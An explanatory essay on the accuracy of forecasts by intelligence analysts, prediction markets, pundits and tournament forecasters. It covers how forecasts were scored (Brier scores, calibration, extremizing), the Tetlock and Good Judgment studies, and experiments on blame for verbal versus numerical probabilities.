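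The researchers replied that some correlation was inevitable. Suppose someone forecasts Toronto's average temperature for each month, then accurately copies a weather website's forecasts. The two sets of figures will be strongly correlated because summer is warmer than winter. To separate this effect from bias, the researchers compared each reader's imputed probabilities with other readers' personal forecasts, which could not have biased that reader. The average correlation was 0.26 when the two sets came from different readers and 0.43 when they came from the same reader. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two sets of figures have in common, here about 7 percent and 18 percent. The researchers concluded that bias accounted for very roughly 12 percent of the variation in imputed probabilities.

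This is a good answer to the correlation of 0.52. The correlation of 0.98 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from only five people. They read different sets of reports, so a reader with harder questions would have scored worse on both measures.

The authors also argued that a verbal forecast need not have a correct numerical meaning. Analysts who write "fair chance" may have no number in mind, and the authors saw no reason to score them on a number they had not written. The authors had measured how accurate the reports were as readers understood them. On this view, bias would help explain why the reports did badly but would not invalidate the result.

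That defence works, but it limits what the study can show. Someone who needed probabilities would have got better ones from the market than from these five people's reading of the reports. We do not know whether the market was better than the analysts who wrote the reports, because nobody asked the analysts for numbers. We also do not know whether the market did well because it combined many opinions. Mandel pointed out that its participants chose which questions to answer and when, and learned how accurate they had been, whereas analysts usually write reports on assigned topics.

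The exchange doesn't change the finding that readers disagreed. If Mandel was right that they fell back on their own opinions, they could do so only because the text was vague enough to allow it. Stastny and Lehner note that a reader who sees "70% chance" is unlikely to read it as any other probability.

Mandel proposed a cleaner test, in which analysts and the market would answer the same questions. Some analysts would use the official probability words and others would use numbers.

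### The Canadian analysts' hidden numbers

A Canadian intelligence unit had already recorded the numerical probabilities that the American researchers lacked. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored forecasts by 15 analysts in the Middle East and Africa division of the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which advises senior Canadian officials. Alan Barnes had promoted the use of numerical probabilities there. From March 2005 to December 2011, analysts put a number out of 10 beside each forecast in the internal version of a report, but the finished version contained only the words.

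The reports contained 3,881 judgments, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. About 16 percent of these forecasts had no numerical probability because they used words such as "could" or "might" that the unit considered too imprecise to translate. Two outside experts then checked what had happened, but could not clearly decide the outcome of about a fifth of the forecasts with numbers, usually because the analyst had not defined the event well enough. After a few other exclusions, 1,514 forecasts remained.

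The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.074, far better than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent every time. Ninety-four percent of the forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent. Calibration was also good, with a typical gap of about 13 percentage points between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

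Most of the calibration error was underconfidence. On average, the analysts' probabilities were about 8 points too close to 50 percent. Underconfidence was greater for forecasts that experts rated as harder or more important for policy. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts became more cautious when mistakes would have serious consequences, because they had to defend their judgments to managers and sceptical officials.

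This fits the idea that fear of blame makes forecasters hedge, but these analysts gave few probabilities between 40 and 60 percent. That count leaves out forecasts worded with "could" or "might," the words an analyst who wanted to avoid commitment would have been most likely to use. When Mandel and Barnes scored those forecasts as 50 percent, the average Brier score rose only to 0.097.

Because the errors followed a pattern, the researchers could correct them after the event. They used a formula that moves probabilities away from 50 percent:

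*t* = *f*ᵃ ÷ (*f*ᵃ + (1 − *f*)ᵃ)

Here *f* is the analyst's probability, *t* is the corrected one, and *a* sets the strength of the correction. The best value of *a* was 2.2, which turns 75 percent into about 92 percent. This correction cut the typical calibration gap from 13 points to 4. A simpler version that Mandel and Barnes made, using only numbers already on the unit's scale, worked almost as well.

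The simpler version changes 9 out of 10 to 10 out of 10 and 1 out of 10 to zero, so an agency that used it would tell officials that some events were certain or impossible when its own analysts had doubts. The researchers fitted the correction to the same forecasts they used to measure the improvement, and they warn other agencies not to copy it before studying their own errors.

The Canadian results do not prove that analysts who use numbers forecast better than those who use words. The Canadian forecasts covered different events from the American ones, and those events may have been easier to predict. Mandel and Barnes also had no comparable group of analysts who wrote without numbers. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, the same researchers later examined 3,622 forecasts and translated probability words into numbers for the 2,013 they could code. These forecasts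 were also well calibrated but underconfident, and the researchers found no evidence that easy topics explained the good results.

### How the US prediction market worked

The American prediction market could have given US agencies a continuous record of accuracy like the Canadian one. ODNI and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, launched it on a classified network in 2010. Participants traded in points because betting with money could have created conflicts of interest.

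Suppose the market offers a share that pays 1 point if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date, and nothing otherwise. If the share costs 0.60 points, the market's probability is about 60 percent. A participant who thinks the chance is 75 percent expects to gain 0.15 points per share, so they have a reason to buy. Buying raises the price, while participants who think the chance is below 60 percent lower it by selling. Participants who are often wrong lose points and then have fewer to bet.

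*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the prediction market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. Yet one official estimated that analysts had only ever cited it in 10 to 20 finished reports. The National Intelligence Council took over the market but later handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that a research agency should not run a permanent service. No other office took it on, and its funding ran out in 2020.

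### Why analysts did not use it

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security officials in 2021 and 2022 to find out why the market and a related forecasting tournament had so little influence on intelligence reports. They sorted the answers under five possible obstacles, and one answer could fall under more than one.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics, including a lack of professional incentives | 60% |
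| Little interest in probabilities among decision-makers | 56% |
| Little awareness that the forecasts were accurate | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Distrust of methods that people could not follow | 8% |

Some of the officials thought fear of blame had played a part. One speculated that mid-level managers would be nervous about numerical forecasts because they "would create accounts of where they were inaccurate". But the category behind the 60 percent also includes complaints that no office was responsible for the market and that it gave a junior analyst's opinion the same weight as a senior one's, so the figure is not a measure of fear of blame.

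Decision-makers' lack of interest had more to do with how useful the forecasts were. One interviewee argued that most important foreign policy choices do not depend on whether an event has a 20 or 40 percent chance of happening. Another said that people who ran forecasting platforms concentrated on questions they could measure and made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". Several officials also wanted to know the reasons behind a forecast, which a market price does not provide.

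The figure for awareness is harder to interpret. One analyst admitted that he had thought the market was for bored colleagues "who did not have an actual job", and a better-known record of accuracy might have changed his mind. But Samotin and colleagues' claim that the market was more accurate than traditional reports relies on Stastny and Lehner's study, which Mandel had disputed. Analysts who saw little value in the market were therefore not necessarily ignoring settled evidence.

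The percentages are also rough. The researchers based the sorting on answers to a question about how to make new forecasting projects permanent, not on a direct question about why this one had failed. They found most of the interviewees through earlier forecasting projects or academic research, and these people may have been more sympathetic to the market than the average analyst. Samotin and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the officials could be wrong about the causes.

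Most of the interviewees who mentioned a lack of interest thought one senior supporter could overcome it by asking to see the market's forecasts or by paying for them. DIA's percentages disappeared after their sponsors left, which gives this view some support but also suggests that such a practice may not last after its supporter leaves.

A rule requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them might last longer, and 60 percent of the interviewees favoured one. An analyst who thought a coup unlikely when the market forecast was 60 percent would have to explain the difference. But one opponent warned that a requirement would "incentivize checking a box", as DIA's rule on percentages may have done.

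## Pundits and academic experts who were scored

Journalists, academics and television commentators forecast many of the same events as intelligence analysts, but no directive governs how they express probabilities. In *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?*, Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues quote the writer Glenn Greenwald calling punditry "the ultimate accountability-free profession". To measure these forecasters' accuracy, researchers can ask them for numerical probabilities or try to score the words they have already published.

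Philip Tetlock asked for numbers. His study ran for almost 20 years, and he published it in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

### Questions that ruled out vague answers

Tetlock recruited 284 people who made their living "commenting or offering advice on political and economic trends", according to an article quoted on the blog ayjay (2010). They included journalists, economists, foreign policy specialists and intelligence analysts. He asked them, for example, whether Quebec would secede from Canada and whether apartheid in South Africa would end peacefully.

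Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, describes the usual format of Tetlock's questions. A question offered three outcomes that covered every possibility, and the expert rated each from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. One question might ask whether economic growth would be below 1.75 percent, between 1.75 and 3.25 percent, or above 3.25 percent. A columnist who writes that "growth could disappoint" can claim success at almost any figure, but on Tetlock's form the columnist would have had to divide ten points among three ranges, one of which had to contain the actual figure.

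The table shows an invented set of ratings, scored by Brier's original method, which adds up the squared errors for all the outcomes.

| Economic growth | Expert's rating | Score if growth falls in this range |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.75% | 1 | 1.26 |
| 1.75% to 3.25% | 6 | 0.26 |
| Above 3.25% | 3 | 0.86 |

Someone who knows nothing and gives each range a one-in-three chance scores 0.67 whatever happens. This expert scores much better if growth is in the middle range, and worse if it is not.

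Donaldson and colleagues put the number of forecasts at 82,361, while Gardner and Tetlock, in an essay for Cato Unbound, put it at about 28,000. The larger figure probably counts the probability for each of three outcomes separately, since a third of 82,361 is about 27,500.

### Experts against simple rules

In their review of the book, Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007) explain that Tetlock compared the experts with simple statistical procedures, uninformed people and well-informed non-experts. Gardner and Tetlock write that the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing.

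Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that the experts did worse than simple formulas that extended the recent past into the future, and much worse than more sophisticated statistical models. He concludes that people who know how often each outcome has occurred would do better to predict the most common one every time.

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) recall that experts in the original study struggled to outperform people from other fields. According to Donaldson and colleagues, the experts also predicted change too often. The US intelligence reports and prediction market that Stastny and Lehner compared similarly overestimated the chance of dramatic events.

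### Foxes, hedgehogs and the media

Better-educated and more popular experts were more confident but no more accurate. Tetlock found a bigger difference between two styles of thinking, which he named after an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" know one big thing and apply it everywhere, like an expert who explains every war by competition for oil. "Foxes" know many small things, combine conflicting evidence, and distrust grand theories. Foxes were better calibrated and better at telling events that would happen from those that would not.

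CXO Advisory, an investment research firm that summarised the book, reports that the media preferred "the more decisive and flamboyant hedgehogs" to foxes. Producers may choose confident guests, or fame may make experts confident. The study's comparison of experts cannot distinguish between these explanations, so it does not show that appearing on television makes people worse at forecasting. Either way, a commentator's prominence is probably a poor guide to their accuracy.

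The same summary describes the best forecasters as moderate foxes who were "prone to hedge their probabilistic bets". In Tetlock's study, hedging meant rating the outcomes 6, 3 and 1 instead of 10, 0 and 0. Such a forecast is cautious but clear, and the expert still loses accuracy if growth falls in the range with the lowest rating.

### "Almost right" and "just off on timing"

Experts whose forecasts had failed often argued that they had not really been wrong. CXO Advisory and Collins list several of their defences.

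- **Off on timing.** The event has not happened yet, but it will.
- **Close call.** The event nearly happened, so the forecast was almost right.
- **Bad luck.** The reasoning was sound, but something unforeseeable intervened.
- **The right mistake.** The error was worth making because the opposite error would have been worse, as when someone overestimates an enemy's strength.

Any of these may be true in a particular case. The trouble with the timing defence is that it would excuse nearly every forecast. If an event has the same chance *f* of happening each year, independently of other years, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is

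1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ

An event with a 5 percent chance each year has a 40 percent chance of happening within ten years and a 92 percent chance within fifty. A forecaster who predicts such an event without setting a deadline will therefore seldom have to admit a mistake.

Tetlock tested whether experts changed their minds as much as they should have when events went against them. His standard was Bayesian updating, the method in the CIA's 1975 handbook. Suppose an expert is 80 percent sure of a theory that communist parties never choose reformers as leaders. Before a new leader takes office, the expert says that a reformer has a 20 percent chance if the theory is right and a 60 percent chance if it is wrong. If a reformer then takes over, the expert's odds on the theory should fall from 4:1 to 4:3, a probability of about 57 percent. An expert who remains 80 percent sure has in effect gone back on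 a bet. Foxes were more willing than hedgehogs to change their minds after a surprise.

He also rescored the forecasts to allow for some of the experts' defences. One way is to treat a near miss as partly true. If an expert gave an event an 80 percent chance and it did not happen, the usual squared error is 0.64. If the scorer accepts that it nearly happened and counts the outcome as 0.3 instead of 0, the error falls to 0.25. This kind of adjustment most helps people who made extreme forecasts, but according to Collins, the hedgehogs still scored worse than the foxes.

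Rescoring forecasts to allow for near misses requires someone to decide which claims of a near miss to believe, and that choice can change the result. Tetlock and colleagues examined forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Nuclear specialists had predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists. Their advantage grew when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, but disappeared when they rescored them as if there had been a nuclear war.

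Experts needed these defences because Tetlock had made them commit themselves, which they seldom have to do in ordinary public debate. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes the typical forecast as saying that, all else being equal, some outcome "might happen" if a government follows a certain path. All else is never equal, and "might happen" can mean anything from a 10 to a 90 percent chance, depending on context.

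### What the study does not show

Journalists often made the results sound worse than they were. In Wired, Lehrer wrote that the pundits "often performed worse than random chance" and that a chimpanzee throwing darts would have beaten the vast majority of them. Tetlock and colleagues reject this reading. They say the study found that experts had trouble beating simple extrapolation, not that they forecast as badly as a chimpanzee would.

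The comparison with chance also depends on the questions asked. Collins mentions the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that Tetlock may be harder on experts than they deserve. Almost any expert would do better than chance on whether Canada will invade Denmark next year, but no researcher would bother to ask that. A test made up of difficult questions can show how experts handle them, but it will understate how much experts know.

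Politicians have used the book to dismiss experts altogether. In *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that citing it to ignore experts on Brexit was a "somewhat dangerous misreading". He said the experts might be wrong, but ignoring them completely is dangerous.

In the book, accuracy fell as events became more distant, but most of the questions looked no more than five years ahead, so the results don't prove that long-range forecasting is futile either. On the few questions that ran for 25 years, specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Tetlock and colleagues present this as a starting point for further work, because the samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think.

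Tetlock's experts were anonymous volunteers who answered questions he had chosen, so they had little to fear from a bad score. When they wrote under their own names, they could choose both the topic and the words. The study did not measure the accuracy of newspaper columns, but it shows that such experts can give probabilities when asked, as Kent's colleagues did about Yugoslavia.

### The open letter to the Federal Reserve

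In November 2010 the US Federal Reserve planned to buy large quantities of bonds, a policy known as quantitative easing, to push down interest rates and encourage employers to hire. On 15 November, 23 economists, investors and writers published an open letter urging the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, to reconsider. Their main warning was that the purchases "risk currency debasement and inflation" (quoted by Equitable Growth, an economics website). They also doubted that the policy would promote employment and worried that it would "distort financial markets" (ThinkAdvisor, 2010).

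The letter gave no probability of inflation, no rate that would count as inflation and no deadline. The employment claim was also hard to check, because even if unemployment fell, the signatories could say it would have fallen without the purchases.

Four years later, unemployment had dropped from 9.8 to 6.1 percent and inflation was low. Reporters interviewed nine of the signatories for Bloomberg's *Fed Critics Say '10 Letter Warning Inflation Still Right* (2014), and all who commented stood by the letter. Together, their defenses relied on almost everything the letter had left unspecified.

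Some signatories reinterpreted the event they had warned about. Jim Grant, who publishes a newsletter on interest rates, said that there was plenty of inflation, "not at the checkout counter, necessarily, but on Wall Street". He meant that the prices of shares and bonds had risen. The letter had not specified consumer prices, so this did not contradict it, though most readers would take a warning about inflation to mean consumer prices.

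Others relied on the missing date. Geoffrey Wood, a retired economics professor, thought everything had turned out as expected but that economists should be more cautious about timing, which he called "close to totally unpredictable". Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, said: "The clever thing forecasters do is never give a number and a date." He was talking about forecasters in general and did not say that the signatories had left out the date for this reason. He then predicted that core inflation, which excludes food and energy, would rise above 2 percent, but said he did not know when.

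The historian Niall Ferguson also pointed to the missing probability. He referred Bloomberg to a blog post in which he had written "Note that word 'risk'", noted that the letter gave no date, and said there was still a risk of inflation. *Just How Infamous Was that Infamous Open Letter to Bernanke?*, a blog post about the dispute, identifies this as one of the signatories' two main replies to their critics.

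Ferguson has a point, because it can be sensible to oppose a policy over a 10 percent chance of disaster, and the warning was not necessarily mistaken if the disaster does not happen. But nearly every monetary policy carries some risk of inflation. The signatories must have thought the risk was unusually high, since they wanted the Federal Reserve to stop, but they did not say how high.

Suppose each signatory had given a probability that consumer prices would rise by more than 5 percent in any 12 months before the end of 2014. Prices never rose that fast. A signatory who said 10 percent would have received an excellent Brier score of 0.01, and one who said 60 percent would have received a poor score of 0.36. Both could have signed the sentence about risk, just as CIA board members with very different odds in mind had approved "a serious possibility".

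The letter's supporters defended its employment claim by describing a weak recovery. The Manhattan Institute's *We Were Right* notes that the labour force was still 1.5 million jobs short of its level in December 2007, before the recession. This shows that the recovery was incomplete, but they would also have needed an estimate of employment without the purchases to show that the purchases had failed.

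US inflation did reach about 9 percent in 2022, after a pandemic and further bond purchases. Because the letter gave no deadline, a signatory could count this as a success, and a critic could reply that a warning is useless if it takes more than 11 years to come true.

### How Hamilton College students scored pundits

In 2011 five students at Hamilton College in New York State tried to score forecasts like these without asking the forecasters for numbers. They studied 26 columnists, politicians and commentators, most of whom they chose at random from widely read columnists and frequent guests on Sunday television programmes. The forecasts dated from September 2007 to December 2008, a period that included a presidential election.

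Donaldson and colleagues built a dictionary that rated predictive language from 1 to 5. A 1 meant the event would not happen, and a 5 meant it definitely would. They gave a 2 to expressions such as "probably not", a 3 to hedges such as "maybe", and a 4 to expressions such as "probably". When they came across a new word, each student rated it and they entered the average in the dictionary. Two students coded each pundit separately, then agreed on a final list.

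They gave a pundit one point for leaning in the right direction, took one away for leaning in the wrong direction and gave nothing for a hedge. The final score was

10 × (right − wrong) ÷ all predictions

The score runs from −10 to 10. The economist Paul Krugman scored 8.2, with 15 predictions right, 1 wrong and 1 hedged. The students then tested whether each pundit had beaten a coin flip, but they compared the number of right predictions with the total, so a hedge counted as a miss. The table's last two columns show how much this choice matters.

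| Pundit | Right | Wrong | Hedged | Score | Share right, hedges as misses | Share right, hedges left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Krugman | 15 | 1 | 1 | 8.2 | 88% | 94% |
| George Will | 18 | 14 | 16 | 0.8 | 38% | 56% |
| Sam Donaldson | 7 | 9 | 9 | −0.8 | 28% | 44% |
| Lindsey Graham | 13 | 27 | 1 | −3.4 | 32% | 33% |

The students classed George Will, a newspaper columnist, as significantly worse than a coin flip. He was right more often than wrong when he took a side, and his poor result came from 16 hedges. Even counting the hedges, the finding of significance depended on an unusual method. The students calculated the chance of getting exactly 18 of 48 predictions right by guessing, which is 2.6 percent. Statisticians normally include the chance of doing even worse, which raises the figure to 5.6 percent, just above the usual 5 percent threshold for significance.

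The students could not use their dictionary to tell a columnist who says "maybe" to everything from one who honestly reports that the odds are about even. There is a case for penalising hedges, since the first columnist tells readers nothing, but doing so also penalises the second.

The students' scale also rewarded exaggeration. In the main score, "will" and "probably will" earned the same point. In a separate analysis, the students used all five ratings and measured the distance between the word and the outcome, coded as 5 if the event happened and 1 if it did not. On that measure, a pundit who believed an event had a 70 percent chance would expect a smaller error from saying "will" (1.2 points on average) than from saying "probably will" (1.6 points).

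| Pundit's wording | Distance if it happens | Distance if it does not | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Will" (5) | 0 | 4 | 1.2 |
| "Probably" (4) | 1 | 3 | 1.6 |
| "Maybe" (3) | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

A smaller distance is better, so this pundit would score best by claiming to be certain. The same is true under the unsquared error that Stastny and Lehner used.

The students did not score predictions that were too vague to test, such as the columnist Maureen Dowd's claim that "Obama will never be at his best around Hillary". A pundit who said "will" about an event that nobody could identify therefore lost no points, even though saying "maybe" about a clear event could lose them. The students also dropped conditional predictions when the condition was not met.

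Television rewards people who sound sure of themselves, and pundits can sound sure at little risk if they are vague about the event or the date. This may explain why the students found "will" and "won't" far more often in their sample than "unlikely", "probable" and "maybe". The vague probability words that worried Kent are therefore only part of the problem in punditry.

Six of the 26 did significantly better than a coin flip by the students' calculation, four did worse, and the other 16 fell in between. The college announced this as *Pundits as Accurate as Coin Toss According to Study*, and the students drew much the same conclusion. But many of the 16 had made too few predictions for any test to show whether they were better or worse than a coin flip. Columnist Kathleen Parker was right about four of six and hedged on the other two, which is consistent with either great skill or luck.

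A coin flip is also a poor standard, because pundits choose what to predict. David Brooks of the New York Times got credit for forecasting that the government would impose new oversight on the economy after the financial crisis, which the students admitted was "low-hanging fruit". Repeated predictions about one event can lower a pundit's score just as easily. Senator Lindsey Graham repeatedly predicted, in different words, that his friend John McCain would win the presidency, and McCain's defeat made many of those predictions wrong at once. Liberals scored better than conservatives, even when the students removed predictions about the November elections, but the students were reluctant to generalise from 16 months in which events had favoured the Democrats.

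A language model could read far more columns than five students can, but whoever instructs it would still have to decide how much certainty "may" expresses and whether to count predictions that are too vague to test.

### Do speakers choose words to protect themselves?

Forecasters have a reason to prefer words if words attract less blame than numbers. Jenkins, Harris and Lark, in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, cite a 1990 study by Erev and Cohen, which found that people prefer to receive probabilities as numbers but to express them in words. This pattern, often called a paradox, makes sense if words are easier to produce and numbers are easier to use.

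This preference also makes sense if people are protecting themselves, because a precise forecast helps the listener but puts the speaker at risk of being wrong. Either motive, or both, could explain the preference. An experimenter could separate them by asking people to forecast the same events in whatever form they liked, after telling half of them that somebody would check the results and publish their names. If that half used more words and fewer numbers than the others, fear of blame would be a better explanation than habit.

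Imprecise numbers may also offer forecasters some protection from blame. Jenkins and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment by Dieckmann and others, in which participants read forecasts of a terrorist attack that turned out to be wrong. They placed less blame on a forecaster who had given a range of probabilities than on one who had given a single percentage.

### Whom audiences blame after a surprise

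Jenkins and colleagues ran three experiments on how people react when an unlikely event happens. In the first, 291 people read that a volcano was erupting and that an expert had estimated the chance of lava travelling 3.5 kilometres. Depending on the group, the expert called this "unlikely", gave it a "20% likelihood", or used both expressions, with either the word or the number first. Participants rated how knowledgeable and trustworthy the expert seemed, then rated the expert again after learning that the lava had gone beyond 3.5 kilometres.

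The expert lost credibility in every group, most after saying "unlikely" and least after saying "20%". Participants also thought the verbal forecast had been the least correct, although the researchers intended "unlikely" and "20%" to mean the same thing. Putting the number in brackets after the word did not help much, as the expert still lost significantly more credibility after saying "unlikely (20% likelihood)" than after giving the number alone.

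The second experiment, with 243 people, used a flood and a forest fire, and included a range of "10–30%". The word again did worst, and the range did about as well as the single figure. In the third, 246 people saw a single figure, a narrow range or a wide range, and the differences were not significant. These results do not support the earlier finding that a range attracts less blame.

One explanation is that "unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening, so the expert seems to have predicted the wrong outcome when it does happen, whereas "20%" reminds people of both possibilities. People may also simply misunderstand the word. In other experiments that Jenkins and colleagues cite, people looked at a chart of past outcomes and completed sentences such as "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km". They tended to choose a distance greater than any on the chart, as if "unlikely"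 meant that something never happened.

Forecasters who expect words to protect them may therefore be mistaken, at least about "unlikely". Using words instead of numbers also had no reliable effect on the expert's ratings before the outcome was known. But the advantage of numbers seems to be limited to cases where an "unlikely" event occurs. In *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty* (2018), the same researchers, Jenkins and Harris, also tested what happens when a "likely" event fails to occur and found no difference between formats. They add that experiments have not consistently found an effect for high probabilities.

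"Unlikely" also leans clearly to one side, so it protects a forecaster less than some other words would. The experiments did not test "could", "may well" or "a risk of". Jenkins and colleagues expect that, when the event happens, an expert who used a positive phrase such as "a chance" would lose about as little credibility as one who gave a number. If the event does not happen, an audience would not notice any error in "there is a chance".

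The participants had other advantages over a pundit's audience, since they judged one expert on one forecast and learned the outcome within minutes. Newspaper readers may wait years and forget the wording by then. Participants were about as willing to evacuate a city or pay for insurance whether the expert had used words or numbers, so even the loss of credibility may have had little effect on what they would do.

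### The cost of giving a number

Forecasters who give numbers face a particular kind of unfair criticism. If they give an event a 70 percent chance and it does not happen, many people will say they were wrong, as the journalist in the Wall Street Journal example did after the Supreme Court's ruling.

A critic who applies this standard will find fault with even a perfect forecaster. Suppose a forecaster gives each of five unrelated events a 70 percent chance, and every probability is exactly right. There is still an 83 percent chance that at least one event will not happen, and with ten such forecasts the chance is 97 percent. The same critic could not fault a rival who said only that each event "may well" happen.

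Being good with numbers helps people avoid the error, but only a little. In the third experiment by Jenkins and colleagues, every forecast was numerical, and participants rated the forecast's correctness from 1 to 5 after the unlikely event had happened. Those who did well on a test of numerical skill gave an average rating of 3.2, compared with 2.8 for the others. Neither group treated the forecast as completely wrong, yet the expert's credibility still fell.

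Tetlock and Mellers describe the same habit among people who judge intelligence agencies. They call it outcome bias, which means judging decisions by how they turned out instead of how well people made them. Hindsight makes it worse because people who know what happened exaggerate how well they foresaw it. Tetlock and Mellers write that an agency judged this way may decide that it is "better to reduce than to increase the targets for the second-guessers".

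A forecaster who says 70 percent can be blamed the first time an event fails to happen, but showing that the figure was sound takes dozens of scored forecasts and someone to keep the record. Few pundits have such a record, and several in the Hamilton study made ten or fewer testable predictions in 16 months.

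## The IARPA forecasting tournament of 2011 to 2015

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the agency behind the classified prediction market, funded a forecasting tournament to find better ways of predicting political events. Thousands of volunteers took part and built up the kind of scored record that few pundits have. Five university-based groups competed. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran at the University of Pennsylvania, won. It gathered more than a million forecasts on over 500 questions.

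### From question to score

IARPA wanted questions that mattered to foreign policy and that judges could settle afterwards. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, quote one on whether Silvio Berlusconi, then Italy's prime minister, would resign, lose an election or confidence vote, or otherwise leave office before 1 January 2012. Listing the ways he could leave prevented later arguments about whether a negotiated departure counted.

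The project's successor website, Good Judgment Open, still words its questions this way. *Will the UK Parliament be dissolved before 12 December 2026?* (2026) specifies that the dissolution settles the question, regardless of when the following election is held.

The tournament worked as follows.

1. IARPA gave every group the same questions, with horizons of a few weeks to several months and criteria fixed in advance, according to *Forecasting Forecaster Accuracy* (2021).
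2. Each group put the questions to volunteers on its own website. Good Judgment's volunteers entered a probability from 0 to 100 percent and could change it as often as they liked until the question closed.
3. Each group combined its volunteers' probabilities by its own method.
4. Judges recorded the outcome. The organisers calculated Brier scores and averaged them over the days each question was open, then over all the questions.
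5. The group with the lowest average won.

Daily scoring rewarded people who revised their forecasts promptly. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days and the event then happens. A forecaster who says 60 percent for 50 days and 90 percent for the rest scores 0.16 on each early day and 0.01 on each later one, an average of 0.085. One who stays at 60 percent averages 0.16, and switching to the right answer on the last day would barely improve that.

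Good Judgment paid volunteers who answered at least 25 questions $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, regardless of accuracy. Its website displayed the scores of the top 10 percent in each experimental group, and other volunteers could see their own scores. So volunteers had a reason to be accurate but faced little public blame for being wrong.

The scoring could be harsh, as it was on a September 2011 question about whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20 percent, the rate at which such events had occurred in past four-month periods. They sensibly lowered their forecasts as time passed, since a steady risk of 20 percent over four months leaves a risk of only about 4 percent for the last 20 days.

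On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass. Trained teams scored 0.72 on the question, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone, and both did far worse than they would have by answering 50 percent throughout. Nobody had foreseen a killing of this kind, but the result does not show that 20 percent was a bad estimate in September.

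### Selection, training and teams

The project's researchers also ran experiments during the tournament. They randomly assigned some volunteers to a 45-minute course in probability and others to no training, and had some work alone and others in teams. The course taught people to start with a reference class, a set of similar past events, and base a first estimate on their frequency. It also taught them to average estimates from different sources and to watch for overconfidence. Team members shared information and criticised one another's reasoning online.

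After the first year, the researchers put the best 2 percent of forecasters, 60 people they called superforecasters, in five teams of 12. The table shows the second year's results. Mellers and colleagues used Brier's original scale of 0 to 2, so their scores are halved here.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
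| Team, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle two weeks, training reduced the score of people working alone by about 8 percent. Untrained teams scored 18 percent lower than untrained individuals, trained teams 28 percent lower and superforecasters 51 percent lower. Training had a less consistent effect than teamwork, and in the second year its effect was statistically significant only in the middle period. But some of the "untrained" volunteers had taken a different course the year before, so the comparison probably understates the effect of training.

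The superforecasters' results did not slip back towards the average in the second year, as would be expected if they had merely been lucky in the first. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports the same result for two years running, which is good evidence of skill. The effect of the elite teams is harder to judge because the project put all 60 of the best forecasters into them and left none working alone for comparison.

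Superforecasters also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams, and answering 95 questions instead of 61. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes frequent updating as the strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy. But updating on later news can't explain the whole advantage, since superforecasters were already well ahead in the first week. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which covers 743 of the project's participants, also links accuracy to cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness.

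The volunteers were well calibrated on the whole, but too ready to claim certainty. When they gave a forecast of 100 percent in the first fifth of the period a question was open, they were right only about 70 percent of the time. In the last fifth, such forecasts were right about 90 percent of the time.

### Weighted and extremized averages

The project combined its volunteers' forecasts in a way that gave more weight to people with better records or more effort, and less to old forecasts. It then pushed the result away from 50 percent, which is called extremizing. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the forecasts, and the weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on add up to 1, the method first averages the logarithms of the odds:

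*L* = *w*₁ ln(*p*₁ ÷ (1 − *p*₁)) + *w*₂ ln(*p*₂ ÷ (1 − *p*₂)) + …

and then turns the average back into a probability:

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*aL*))

An exponent *a* greater than 1 makes the forecast more extreme. Mandel and Barnes applied the same kind of correction to the Canadian analysts' probabilities. In an example from Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, the project raises an average of 80 percent to 95 percent and lowers one of 30 percent to 15 percent, which implies an *a* of about 2.1.

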